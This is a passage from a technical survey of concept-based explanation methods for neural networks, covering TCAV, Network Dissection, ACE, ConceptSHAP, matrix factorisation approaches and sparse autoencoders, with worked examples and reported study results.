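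Both papers treat the voted labels as clean, so neither measures the errors that the vote introduces. Those errors affect accuracy differently from random ones. Flipping a fifth of the labels at random lowered the species accuracy of Park and colleagues' model by 24 points. The voted labels differ from the workers' marks almost as often, yet models trained on them identify species more accurately than models trained on the marks. A mistake that is the same for every bird of a species makes the species easier to recognise, so high accuracy does not show that the labels are correct.

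## Labelled example sets put to a finished network

Hand labels can also help explain a finished network without retraining it. The labels belong to a separate collection of images, called a probe set. Researchers run the network on these images and look for links between its activations and the labels. The explanation can only use concepts for which somebody has collected examples, and the network may not represent all of them.

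### TCAV: a direction for each concept

The most influential method of this kind is Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), which Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. A user who wants to know how much hooked beaks matter to a network's "parrot" score would proceed as follows:

1. Collect some photographs that show hooked beaks and a second set of random photographs.
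2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations at one layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart. Its boundary is a flat surface. The vector at right angles to that surface, pointing towards the hooked beaks, is the concept activation vector $v$.
4. For each photograph $x$ of a parrot, calculate how fast the parrot score rises as the activations move in the direction of $v$.
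5. Work out the share of parrot photographs for which the score rises. This share is the TCAV score.

The quantity in step 4 is a directional derivative. If $h(x)$ stands for the activations and $g$ for the rest of the network, from that layer to the parrot score, it is

$$S(x) = \nabla g(h(x)) \cdot v,$$

where the gradient $\nabla g$ lists how strongly the score responds to each activation.

Suppose the layer has only two activations and $v = (0.6, 0.8)$. For four photographs of parrots, the gradients are $(2, 1)$, $(3, -1)$, $(1, -0.7)$ and $(-1, 0.5)$. The first gives $S = 2 \times 0.6 + 1 \times 0.8 = 2.0$, and the others give 1.0, 0.04 and −0.2. Three of the four values are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.75. The method uses only the sign of $S$, so the third photograph counts as much as the first, even though a small step along $v$ barely changes its parrot score.

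Even a meaningless set of images produces a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with new random photographs in each run. They keep a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5, the value that indicates no consistent effect. In one layer of an image classifier, this test removed a high but spurious score linking "dotted" to zebras.

TCAV's main advantage is that users can test any concept they can collect examples of, whereas a bottleneck model has a fixed list of concepts. Sometimes 30 pictures from an image search were enough. Kim and colleagues found that "red" mattered to the class "fire engine" in a widely used classifier, and that "female" mattered to "apron", though neither concept was among the network's classes. They also examined a model that grades diabetic eye disease. For mild cases, the model was sensitive to a kind of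 aneurysm that doctors associate with a higher grade, which is consistent with its tendency to grade mild cases as moderate.

However, the vector represents whatever distinguishes the examples from the random photographs, which may include more than the user intended. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to a vector for "CEO", pinstripes came first, apparently because the vector also represented business clothing.

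### Network Dissection: a name for each unit

Network Dissection starts with a single unit of the network and looks for a concept to name it after, whereas TCAV starts with a concept and looks for a direction. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) built the Broden probe set for Network Dissection by merging five existing image collections. Broden covers 1,197 concepts, including objects, parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours. Most of its labels mark the exact pixels that show the concept.

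A unit in an image network produces a map of how strongly it responds at each place in the image. Bau and colleagues find the level that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of places across the whole probe set, and mark the regions above it. They then compare these regions with the labelled regions of every concept:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{area that both mark}}{\text{area that at least one marks}}.$$

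The unit is named after the concept with the highest intersection over union, provided that this value is above 0.04. The threshold is low enough that a unit could be named "beak" with about 92% of its marked area outside any beak. For example, if a unit's regions cover 1,000 pixels, the labelled beaks cover 1,080 and the two share 80, they cover 2,000 pixels together and the value is 80/2,000, or exactly 0.04.

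Bau and colleagues asked crowdworkers whether each automatic name described most of the image patches to which its unit responded most strongly. They tested only units for which people had already written a description that other people accepted. In the last of five layers, the workers approved 71% of the automatic names and 91% of the human descriptions. In the first layer, they approved 37% and 82%. Bau and colleagues attribute the 37% to the vocabulary, because Broden's colours and textures described only a minority of the early units well.

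If a unit responds to something missing from the probe set, it gets either no name or the name of the nearest available concept. If the labels include "beak" but not "hooked beak", a detector of hooked beaks would look like a detector of beaks in general. A unit can also get a poor name for other reasons. People described one unit as detecting windows, but the algorithm matched it with a chequered texture. Another unit responded to both horses and dogs, which no single label covers. Poeta and colleagues describe two later methods that help with such cases. Net2Vec represents a concept by a weighted combination of units, and Compositional Explanations describes a unit by a logical formula such as "horse or dog". Both still depend on the labels in the probe set.

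The number of units matched to a concept is also a poor measure of how well a network works. Bau and colleagues randomly rotated the activations in one layer and adjusted the next layer to compensate. The network's outputs stayed the same, but the number of different concepts matched by single units fell by 80%.

### One network, two labelled sets

If a probe set only helps to reveal what is inside a network, two reasonable probe sets should lead to similar explanations. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, using a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. They explained the network once with 19,733 images from ADE20k and once with 10,103 from Pascal, two collections within Broden that have labels for objects and their parts.

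The first test used a simple method that predicts the network's output as a weighted sum of the labelled concepts. The most important concepts for "hockey arena" included "grandstand", "goal" and "ice rink" with ADE20k, but were "plaything" and "road" with Pascal. For "corn field", "dog" was among the top concepts with Pascal but not with ADE20k.

Network Dissection gave names to 123 units with both ADE20k and Pascal. Some pairs of names were close, such as "plant" and "potted plant", but 60 units got very different names according to the main text, or 69 according to the appendix. One unit was a "pool table" detector according to ADE20k and a "horse" detector according to Pascal, and another changed from "tent" to "bus". Ramaswamy and colleagues found that only 7 of the 69 units passed the 0.04 threshold for both of their names, so few of them seem to respond to both things.

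For TCAV, they trained a vector for each of 32 common concepts on each set and measured the cosine similarity of the two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. These are the results for five concepts chosen at random, with the AUC of each classifier:

| Concept | AUC, ADE20k | AUC, Pascal | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.27 |
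| Box | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.09 |
| Pole | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.06 |
| Bag | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.01 |
| Rock | 0.93 | 0.83 | −0.02 |

The mean similarity over all 32 concepts was below 0.1. Two random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are nearly at right angles, so the two vectors for "rock" were about as similar as two random vectors. Yet both classifiers recognised rocks well within their own collection. Many directions can separate two groups of points in so large a space, and a classifier can be accurate with any of them. Which one it finds hardly matters for classification, but it matters for TCAV because TCAV interprets the direction itself.

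Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect the cause is that the collections contain different kinds of images. Dogs appear in 12% of the Pascal images and 0.5% of the ADE20k images. Pascal's bedroom images tend to show a person or an animal on a bed, while ADE20k's show the whole room. A vector for "bed" trained on Pascal could therefore partly represent the person or animal on the bed.

They recommend probe sets that resemble the network's training data. Their suggested check replaces the network's last layer with a new one, trained on the probe set to reproduce the original network's predictions. The new layer could use all the activations, not just the labelled concepts, but it matched only 63.7% of the predictions with Pascal and 75.7% with ADE20k. They treat these figures as upper bounds on how much of the network's behaviour an explanation from that probe set can capture. In a similar check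 on a bottleneck model for birds, where the probe photographs came from the same collection as the training data, the figure was 89.3%. The advice is sound but hard to follow, because few large collections have concept labels. For a new task, following it often means labelling images by hand, and existing probe sets are appealing in large part because they avoid that work.

### Random variation in vectors and scores

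TCAV results also vary when the labelled set stays the same, because each run draws new random photographs. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, analysed this variation mathematically and measured it with images, tables, text and vision-language models. The variance of the concept activation vector is roughly proportional to $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of random examples.

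The TCAV score often does not settle in the same way. Its variance falls at first and then levels off. Wenkmann and Garreau attribute this to inputs whose sensitivity $S$ is close to zero. In the example with four parrots, changing $v$ from $(0.6, 0.8)$ to $(0.55, 0.835)$ turns the vector by less than four degrees but changes the third photograph's sensitivity from 0.04 to about −0.03, which lowers the TCAV score from 0.75 to 0.5. If an input's sensitivity is exactly zero for the vector that a very large sample would give, even a tiny deviation from that vector can make it positive or negative. *α-TCAV* (2026) also notes that stable vectors do not guarantee stable scores.

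Wenkmann and Garreau therefore advise users who want a reliable score to divide their random examples among several runs and average the results, since the variance falls in proportion to the number of runs. They advise users who need the vector itself, for example to steer a model, to put all the examples into one run. For these users they recommend a simpler vector, the mean activation of the concept examples minus that of the random ones, which takes much less computation and is at least as stable for the same effort.

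This does not remove the differences Ramaswamy and colleagues found, because in Wenkmann and Garreau's analysis the labelled examples stay fixed and the vector approaches a limit that depends on them. Vectors for "rock" from ADE20k and Pascal would each become more stable but could still point in different directions. Wenkmann and Garreau also cite experiments by Nicolson and colleagues in which vectors for one concept differed between layers, overlapped with vectors for related concepts and depended on where in the image the concept appeared.

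### Concepts that are hard to detect or too many to use

Explaining "bathroom" by "toilet" suggests that the network recognises the toilet and infers the room from it. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that this is doubtful if toilets are harder to recognise than bathrooms. To compare how hard they are to recognise, they trained linear classifiers for the labelled concepts on the activations of a standard image network. They measured average precision, which is high when a classifier ranks images with a concept above those without it, and adjusted it so that scores for rare and common labels could be compared.

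The median score was 7.6% for Broden's concepts and 37.5% for the scenes they are supposed to explain. It was 2.3% for the bird attributes and 65.9% for the species. For each of ten scenes, the five concepts that an existing method ranked as most important included at least one that was harder to detect than the scene itself. "Bathroom" scored 43.3%, and all five of its concepts scored lower, from 39.9% for "toilet" to 9.6% for "screen door".

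Some of these low scores may come from a shortage of examples, since a concept needed only slightly more than ten positive images to be included. The network could also combine many weak signs of a toilet without detecting toilets reliably. The results make it less likely that the network simply detects parts first and then uses them to recognise the scene, though they do not prove that the explanations are false. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using only concepts that are easier to learn than the class, which they regard as necessary but not sufficient for a correct explanation. This rule improves faithfulness but removes many of the concepts people might ask about.

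The number of concepts people can handle also limits how many an explanation can use. Ramaswamy and colleagues recruited 125 crowdworkers, most of whom had to mark which concepts were present in a photograph and then guess which of four scenes the network had predicted. With 8 concepts, they found 71.7% of those present and took a median of 17.4 seconds per image. With 32 concepts, they found 56.8% and took 46.2 seconds. The longer lists did not help them predict the network's output. They were right 64.8% of the time with 8 concepts and 63.6% with 32. Another group, who saw only example images for each class, reached 60.0% in less time.

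When asked to weigh simplicity against correctness, 82% of participants preferred explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and 6% chose 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that 32 is the upper limit. This limit reflects participants' preferences more than a sudden failure of understanding, as recognition was already falling between 8 and 16 concepts. It applies to a single explanation, so a probe set can still contain 1,197 concepts if the method selects a few for each explanation.

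### Information that a network contains but may not use

An explanation can cite a concept only if the concept is detectable in the network's activations. In the bird experiment by Koh and colleagues, linear probes on the ordinary network predicted concepts correctly about 91% of the time, compared with 97% for the bottleneck models. On the knee X-rays, the probes' gradings correlated with the true ones at 0.72, compared with 0.84 for the bottleneck models. Poeta and colleagues take the 91% to mean that the ordinary network has learned many of the concepts without being taught them.

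The accuracy figure alone is weak evidence for this, since most of the labels are "no". The F1 score is more informative, and at 0.77 against 0.92 it shows that the probes detected many attributes. But the voted labels are the same for every bird of a species, so a probe could predict "black wing" from the network's information about the species, even if the network does not represent wing colour.

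Even an accurate probe does not show that the network uses the concept. Koh and colleagues point out that a probe offers no clear way to change the network's representation of one concept alone, so it is hard to test whether that concept affects the output. TCAV goes further by measuring how the output responds to changes along the concept's direction, but that direction can also include other features the network uses.

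Suppose one activation measures green plumage, another measures hooked beaks, and the network computes its parrot score as three times the green activation. The beak has no effect on the score, and the gradient is $(3, 0)$ for every photograph. If most of the hook-beaked birds in the probe set are also green, the classifier may learn the vector $(0.6, 0.8)$. Every parrot then has a sensitivity of $3 \times 0.6 = 1.8$, and the TCAV score for "hooked beak" is 1, the highest possible. Repeating the test with new random photographs gives the same result, so the concept passes the significance test. If colour and beak shape varied independently in the examples, the vector could be $(0, 1)$, and every sensitivity would be zero.

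Kim and colleagues showed that TCAV can give the right answer when the examples separate the concepts. They trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written in each image. The captions always matched the picture for one network and were less reliable for the others. To see whether each network relied on the picture or the caption, they tested it on images without captions. All four networks still recognised cabs well, and the TCAV score for the picture was high. For cucumbers, accuracy without captions rose as the training captions became less reliable, and so did the TCAV score for the picture. When 50 crowdworkers judged two of the networks from maps of influential pixels, they identified the more important source only 52% of the time, which is close to chance. The TCAV results are good evidence for the method's causal faithfulness, but captions and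 pictures are unusually easy to separate, and it would be harder to collect photographs that isolate, for example, the hook of a beak.

### Regions and edited inputs

Concept Activation Regions, a method that Poeta and colleagues describe, responds to these problems by replacing the linear classifier with one whose boundary can curve, so that a concept corresponds to a region of the activation space. This helps when a concept's examples form several clusters that no flat surface separates from the rest. The score is the share of a class's inputs whose activations fall within the region. It is sometimes high where TCAV's is low, which the method's developers attribute to the better classifier. The classifier may well detect the concept better, but a high score for hooked beaks in photographs of parrots shows only that the activations usually indicate a hooked beak, which would be true whether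 or not the network used the beak to identify parrots.

Editing a concept in the input tests more directly whether a network uses it. The Causal Concept Effect (CaCE) is the average difference in a network's output between inputs with a concept and otherwise identical inputs without it. If the average predicted probability of "parrot" is 0.90 with hooked beaks and 0.85 with straight ones, the effect is 0.05. The edited images come from a controlled process or from a generative model trained to add and remove the concept. Poeta and colleagues report that CaCE identified causal concepts better than TCAV in experiments by CaCE's developers. The measured effect depends on the quality of the editing. If the generative model also makes the plumage less green when it straightens the beak, the measured effect includes the effect of the colour change.

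Changing one thing at a time is easier with text. CEBaB pairs restaurant reviews with edited versions in which one concept, such as the food or the service, has a different value. Researchers can run a finished model on both versions, measure how much its output changes and compare this with the effect that an explanation predicts. This resembles Madsen and colleagues' test of causal faithfulness, but it changes the input instead of an internal variable. It requires more annotation than TCAV because someone must provide edited texts as well as labels.

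The Causal Proxy Model uses these pairs to train a copy of the original model to imitate the original's outputs on both versions of a review. The trained copy then needs only the original review to estimate how changing a concept would affect the output. Poeta and colleagues report that its estimates were closer to the true changes than those of TCAV and the other methods compared. Because the estimates come from the copy, they explain the original model only to the extent that the two behave alike.

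## Image parts grouped without labels

Unsupervised methods need no probe set. They group image parts or activations that are similar inside the network, and may find concepts that no one would have listed. But many groupings explain the network's output equally well, and only some consist of things people would recognise.

### ACE: segments, clusters and scores

Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, introduced ACE, which explains one class of a trained image classifier at a time. Given 50 photographs of parrots, it works as follows:

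1. Cut each photograph into 15, 50 and 80 segments, so that the pieces range from patches of colour to whole parts of the bird.
2. Scale each segment to the network's input size, with grey filling the empty space, and record its activations at a late layer.
3. Sort the segments into 25 clusters by the distance between their activations.
4. Keep the 40 segments nearest to the centre of each cluster, and drop clusters that are small or come from only a few photographs.
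5. Calculate a TCAV score for each remaining cluster, using its segments as the concept's examples.

Ghorbani and colleagues applied ACE to 100 of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The most important concept for "basketball" was the players' jerseys, not the ball. They checked 50 training photographs of the class and found a jersey in 48. A TCAV user would have found this only by thinking of jerseys and collecting examples of them.

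In a test of coherence, 30 people had to find the odd one out among six images. They were right 99% of the time with ACE's clusters and 97% with hand-labelled concepts from the Broden probe set. They also judged four segments from one cluster more meaningful than four random segments in 95.6% of cases. But when participants described a cluster in one word, only 56% on average chose the most common word or a synonym. For one cluster, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head".

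Ghorbani and colleagues also checked whether the network relied on the clusters. They assigned the segments of 1,000 new photographs to the nearest concepts, then removed or added concepts in order of importance. Removing the top five made the network misclassify more than 80% of the photographs it had classified correctly, and adding only the top five restored about 80% of the original accuracy. In another test, they scattered segments from a class's four most important concepts over a blank image. The network still classified more than 80% of these images correctly for 20 of the 100 classes, so its predictions for those classes depended little on how the parts were arranged.

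### Searching for a complete set

These results are averages over classes, and ACE does not ensure that the clusters it finds for a given class are enough to predict it. TCAV scores each cluster separately, and Yeh and colleagues point out that ten concepts with high scores may still explain a model's predictions poorly. They therefore search for concepts with a high completeness score, which is the share of accuracy that the concept scores alone can recover.

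Their method represents each concept by a direction in the activation space. A patch of an image scores highly on the concept if its activations point the same way, and low scores count as zero. The method then adjusts the directions, together with the small network that translates concept scores back into activations, to maximise

$$\log p(\text{correct class} \mid \text{concept scores}) + \lambda_1 N - \lambda_2 O.$$

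$N$ is the average similarity between a concept and the training patches nearest to it, and $O$ is the average similarity between different concepts. The original network does not change. Any directions that preserve the output would satisfy completeness alone, so the two extra terms are included to favour concepts with closely matching examples and little overlap.

To test this, Yeh and colleagues made images from 15 kinds of shape in random colours, with labels that depended on only five of the shapes. People looked at the ten patches nearest to each discovered concept and chose the shape the patches had in common. They found all five relevant shapes with the new method, compared with an average of 3.0 with ACE and 3.9 with principal component analysis (PCA), a standard method that summarises data by its main directions of variation.

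The method found four concepts in a classifier of film reviews, with a completeness of 0.97. Two consisted mostly of negative phrases and two mostly of positive ones. Yeh and colleagues note that one positive concept often contains strong praise, while the phrases in the other seem to discuss the plot without directly praising or criticising the film. Adding the plot phrases to the end of reviews still raised the average score from 0.516 to 0.594, while adding the strong praise raised it to 0.678.

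### ConceptSHAP: dividing the score among concepts

A completeness score belongs to the whole set. To divide it, Yeh and colleagues use the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint gain. If $\eta(S)$ is the completeness of a subset $S$ of the $m$ concepts, the ConceptSHAP score of concept $i$ is

$$s_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(m-|S|-1)!}{m!}\left[\eta(S \cup \{i\}) - \eta(S)\right].$$

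This score is the concept's average gain in completeness over all orders in which the concepts could be added. No other scoring rule satisfies all four of these conditions: the scores sum to the total, interchangeable concepts score the same, a concept that never adds anything scores zero, and when two completeness measures are added, each concept's scores under them are added too.

Suppose an algorithm has found three concepts in a bird classifier: hooked beaks, green plumage and open water. In these photographs all the hook-beaked birds are green and all the others are not, so beak and plumage carry the same information. Either of them alone, or both together, gives a completeness of 0.6. Water alone gives 0.3, and water with either or both of the others gives 0.9. The gains in each order are:

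| Order of adding | Beak | Plumage | Water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beak, plumage, water | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Beak, water, plumage | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Plumage, beak, water | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Plumage, water, beak | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Water, beak, plumage | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Water, plumage, beak | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Average | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

All three concepts score 0.3, although the beak alone predicts twice as much as the water alone. If the algorithm had not found the plumage, the beak would have scored 0.6. A ConceptSHAP score therefore depends on which other concepts are in the set. This matters because discovery methods often return near-duplicates. ACE, for example, found wavy, calm and shiny sea as three separate concepts.

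### From clusters to matrix factorisation

ACE also discards a lot of information. Three rounds of segmentation turn 50 photographs into about 7,250 segments, of which at most 1,000 remain after step 4. Each segment belongs to one cluster or to none, so a segment with both a beak and some plumage can't count towards both. The ICE method from *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors* (Zhang, Madumal and colleagues, 2020) replaces clustering with matrix factorisation, which keeps all the activations and allows mixtures.

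An image classifier's last feature map has a list of activations for each position in the image. ICE stacks these lists, from all positions in all images of a class, into a table $V$ and approximates it by a product of two smaller tables:

$$V \approx SP, \qquad S \ge 0,\; P \ge 0.$$

Each row of $P$ is a concept, represented as a direction in the activation space. Each row of $S$ gives the amount of every concept at one position. Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) finds the $S$ and $P$ that minimise the difference between $V$ and $SP$. Clustering is a special case in which each row of $S$ has one 1 and zeros elsewhere. PCA also produces a product of two tables but allows negative amounts, so a position might contain −2 of a concept.

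Because $SP$ has the same form as the original activations, the rest of the network can process it, and a researcher can measure how much the output changes. At the last layer, the class score is a weighted sum, so each concept's contribution is its average amount times a fixed weight.

*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) applies NMF to random crops of images. It uses the images that the network assigns to a class, including those it gets wrong, to explain the network rather than the human labels. If a concept is unclear, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops where it is strongest and factorises their activations at an earlier layer, which splits the concept into sub-concepts. To measure a concept's importance, CRAFT randomly scales down the amounts of all concepts and calculates how much of the resulting variation in the output is due to that concept, including its interactions with others.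 Removing concepts in order of this importance lowered the class score faster than removing them in order of TCAV score.

Their user study measured whether explanations help people to predict a model's decisions. Participants saw images with the model's predictions and explanations, and then had to predict its output for new images. The utility score is their accuracy divided by that of people who had trained without explanations:

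| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Kinds of leaf | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of six pixel-importance methods | 1.34 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| ACE | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
| CRAFT | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |

On huskies and wolves, participants had to discover a bias in the classifier, and CRAFT raised their accuracy from about 62% to 94%. On foxes, which Fel and colleagues chose as an example of complex failures, participants did worse with either concept method than without explanations. The study tests usefulness better than an odd-one-out task does, but it did not ask participants to name a concept, and they can learn that a certain group of crops means "wolf" without knowing what the crops have in common.

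### Models that learn their own concepts

ACE, ICE and CRAFT explain a network that already exists. Other researchers build new models that learn unlabelled concepts during training. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) describes how the self-explaining neural network (SENN) of 2018 does this. One network computes concept values, another computes how relevant each concept is to the particular input, and the output is the sum of the values weighted by relevance. BotCL (2023) adds an attention mechanism to score the concepts and a loss that encourages different classes to activate different ones. The concepts in these models determine the output, so there is no reconstruction error. But the concepts still have no names, and the models do not explain an existing network.

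De Santis, Bich and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models*, compared both with their own successor, LCBM. One task was the bird data, with 112 concepts. In the other, the models saw pairs of handwritten digits and learned to predict the sum, with ten concepts. De Santis and colleagues matched the discovered concepts with human labels and calculated the F1 score:

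| Model | Birds: accuracy | Birds: F1 | Digit sums: accuracy | Digit sums: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SENN | 44.8% | 0.41 | 59.6% | 0.58 |
| BotCL (contrastive version) | 51.1% | 0.37 | 44.8% | 0.45 |
| LCBM | 60.5% | 0.55 | 75.4% | 0.81 |
| Ordinary network | 68.0% | – | 73.5% | – |

LCBM largely rediscovered the ten digits, although its only labels were the sums. On the birds, its concepts matched the human attributes much less well. LCBM also gives up some transparency for accuracy. Each concept is on or off, but it comes with 128 further numbers, which the model uses to calculate the concept's weight for each image. Two photographs with the same concepts switched on can therefore get different weights, and the explanation does not include the reasons. The concept embedding models in the supervised bird experiments had a similar problem.

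### Equally complete and differently meaningful

Accurate reconstruction limits how poor the predictive coverage can be. Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, prove that

$$\text{lowest possible output error} \;\le\; \text{output error after reconstruction} \;\le\; L \times \text{reconstruction error}.$$

The first quantity is the error of the best possible prediction of the network's output from the concepts, and $L$ is the most that the rest of the network can magnify a change in the activations. The result holds for clustering, PCA, NMF and other methods, however the researcher fitted them. If the reconstruction is exact, the concepts are complete. The bound is loose in practice. In a standard image classifier, the output error was between a tenth and a quarter of the bound, partly because most reconstruction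 errors lay in directions that hardly affect the output.

However, Kůr and colleagues add that their guarantees do not cover whether the concepts mean anything to people. For example, suppose a layer has two activations, one for hooked beaks and one for green plumage, and three patches have the values (2, 1), (1, 1) and (1, 2). One factorisation uses the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), which represent beak and plumage separately. Another uses (2, 1) and (1, 2), which each mix the two. In the second factorisation, the first patch consists only of the first concept, the last patch only of the second, and the middle patch of a third of each. Both factorisations reproduce every value exactly without negative numbers, so both have a completeness of 1.

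The pure and blended concepts lead to different explanations. Suppose the parrot score is three times the beak activation, which gives the middle patch a score of 3. The pure concepts attribute all of it to the beak and nothing to the plumage. The blended concepts attribute 2 to "hooked and somewhat green" and 1 to "green and somewhat hooked". Both attributions add up to the correct score, but only the pure concepts show that plumage has no effect. Preferring explanations with few concepts per patch would not help, because it would select the blended pair.

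Fel and colleagues acknowledge that the factorisation is generally not unique, and the usual algorithm only finds a solution that small changes cannot improve. Starting the algorithm from a different point can therefore produce different concepts.

Zhang and colleagues found the same conflict in real networks. PCA preserved the networks' predictions best, NMF came close and clustering was worst. They then showed 157 people images with one concept highlighted and asked which of five sets of examples the concept belonged to. Guessing would be right 20% of the time.

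| Network and images | NMF | Clustering | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 74.4% | 66.3% | 37.8% |
| Inception-V3, ImageNet | 62.6% | 44.8% | 40.0% |
| ResNet50, birds | 81.1% | 78.6% | 57.0% |

The method with the best predictive coverage produced the concepts that people recognised least. NMF was significantly better than PCA for all three networks, but significantly better than clustering for only one. Zhang and colleagues suggest that NMF does well because the activations in these networks are never negative, so directions that point to negative values mean little. This is a plausible reason to prefer NMF to PCA, but the example with beaks and plumage shows that non-negativity doesn't single out one factorisation.

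### When an algorithm can recover the true factors

Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues (2022), in *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?*, ask under what conditions an algorithm must find the right directions. They assume that a list of true factors $z$, such as beak length and wingspan, generates each image, and that the activations are a linear mixture of them, $e = Dz$. A method with the matrix of directions $M$ identifies the factors if

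$$Me = PSz,$$

where $P$ changes only the order of the factors and $S$ only their scale. Each discovered concept then corresponds to exactly one true factor.

Earlier work had proved that no unsupervised method can guarantee this without further assumptions. Leemann and colleagues state four sets of assumptions that are sufficient:

- PCA succeeds if the factors are uncorrelated, vary by different amounts and lie at right angles in the activation space. If two factors varied equally, the data would look the same after a rotation, and PCA could not tell which directions were the true ones.
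- Independent component analysis (ICA), which searches for statistically independent directions, succeeds if the factors are independent and at most one of them follows a bell curve. They need not be at right angles.
- Disjoint mechanism analysis allows correlated factors, but a small change in each factor must affect different pixels.
- Independent mechanism analysis relaxes this condition. The effects on the pixels may overlap but must be at right angles to each other.

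Images of birds don't meet the conditions for PCA and ICA, because hooked beaks and green plumage tend to occur together in parrots. Disjoint mechanisms suit these images better because the beak and the wing occupy different pixels, although the length and colour of a beak share the same ones. The last two methods also require that the network not respond to any change in the image that the factors do not explain. In experiments where the factors were known, these two methods matched them up to 29% better than competing methods.

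These results help explain why discovery works so well in some tests. The shapes in Yeh and colleagues' images appeared independently of one another, which is rarely true of the parts of real objects. The theorems are less useful for a real classifier, because nobody can check their assumptions about the true factors without already knowing a good deal about those factors. The theorems also assume as many factors as activations, whereas ICE typically looks for ten or so concepts among about 2,000 activations. The list does not include the clustering used in ACE or the NMF used in ICE and CRAFT.

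### What naming by people can settle

One reply is that uniqueness doesn't matter much, because a person can look at the groups, name the clear ones and ignore the rest. This often works. People can recognise the jerseys ACE found, and the police logo it found on police vans, without a proof that the concepts are unique, and a badly blended concept will often look incoherent.

However, people only partly agree on the names. Agreement was 56% in Ghorbani and colleagues' study. Zhang and colleagues asked participants to describe concepts in one or two words and measured how similar the descriptions were using word vectors, where 1 means identical. The average similarity was between 0.57 and 0.70 for NMF and between 0.49 and 0.59 for PCA, and the difference between methods was significant only for the birds. Participants also judged their own understanding poorly. With ResNet50 on ImageNet,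 they were 78% confident in their matches for both methods, although they were right half as often with PCA as with NMF.

CRAFT's concepts were harder to tell apart than ACE's high score would suggest. Given five crops, machine-learning experts found the odd one out 70% of the time and laypeople 61%. With sub-concepts, these rates rose to 75% and 67%, but only the laypeople's improvement was significant. The test was demanding because the odd crop came from another concept of the same class, but users of the explanation have to make the same distinction.

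Inspecting examples also reveals only part of what a concept does. ACE shows the segments nearest to a cluster's centre, and Zhang and colleagues showed five images that scored highly on each concept. If the strongest examples are all hooked beaks, people will reasonably call the concept "hooked beak", even if weaker activations come from curved claws and add to the parrot score in other photographs. If two factorisations both produce groups that are easy to name, people can't choose between them by looking at the groups.

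Naming discovered concepts is quick and inexpensive. Zhang and colleagues paid each participant $5 for about half an hour, plus $1 for high accuracy. At ten concepts per class, as in their study, ImageNet would have 10,000 concepts. One person spending 20 seconds on each could name them all in about 56 hours, though several people would have to name each concept to measure agreement. Naming every concept once takes fewer judgements than adding a single attribute to the bird data by hand, because people judge only a few examples of each concept and never check the name against the remaining photographs.

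## Sparse autoencoders: find the concepts first, name them afterwards

Clustering and matrix factorisation usually return about ten concepts for one class. A sparse autoencoder instead learns one dictionary for a whole layer of a network. The dictionary can have thousands of entries, and it often has more entries than the layer has activations, but each input uses only some of them. Researchers first used sparse autoencoders to study language models and have since built image classifiers from them.

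### How a sparse autoencoder works

An autoencoder learns to reproduce its own input, which here is the list of activations $a$ at one layer of the network under study. The encoder computes a strength for each dictionary entry $k$:

$$h_k = \max(0,\; w_k \cdot a + b_k).$$

The decoder multiplies each strength by the entry's dictionary vector $d_k$ and adds up the results, so the reconstruction is $\hat{a} = \sum_k h_k d_k$. (Most versions also add a constant.) Training adjusts $w_k$, $b_k$ and $d_k$ to minimise

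$$\|a - \hat{a}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_k h_k.$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes using many entries, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The dictionary vectors usually have length 1, since otherwise longer vectors with smaller strengths could give the same reconstruction with a smaller penalty. A newer version, called TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest strengths for each input, where the researcher chooses $k$.

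Suppose a layer has two activations and the dictionary has entries for hooked beak, with the vector (1, 0), and green plumage, with (0, 1), plus a third entry with (0.6, 0.8). A photograph of a parrot gives the activations (1.2, 1.6). The dictionary can reproduce them exactly with 1.2 of the beak and 1.6 of the plumage, or with 2 of the third entry alone. If $\lambda$ is 0.1, the penalty is 0.28 for the first solution and 0.20 for the second, so training favours the second. The encoder can learn to turn the beak entry off for the parrot. With weights of (1, −0.75) and $b_k = 0$, the beak's strength is $1.2 - 0.75 \times 1.6 = 0$ for the parrot, but 1 for a hawk with the activations (1, 0).

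The parrot's description is now short, but it leaves out the hooked beak. Sparsity keeps explanations brief but doesn't ensure that their entries match the concepts people use.

### Discover-then-Name

Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *Discover-then-Name*, built a concept bottleneck model from such a dictionary in three steps:

1. Train a sparse autoencoder on the features that CLIP computes for CC3M, a collection of captioned images. For one version of CLIP, the dictionary has 8,192 entries for 1,024 features.
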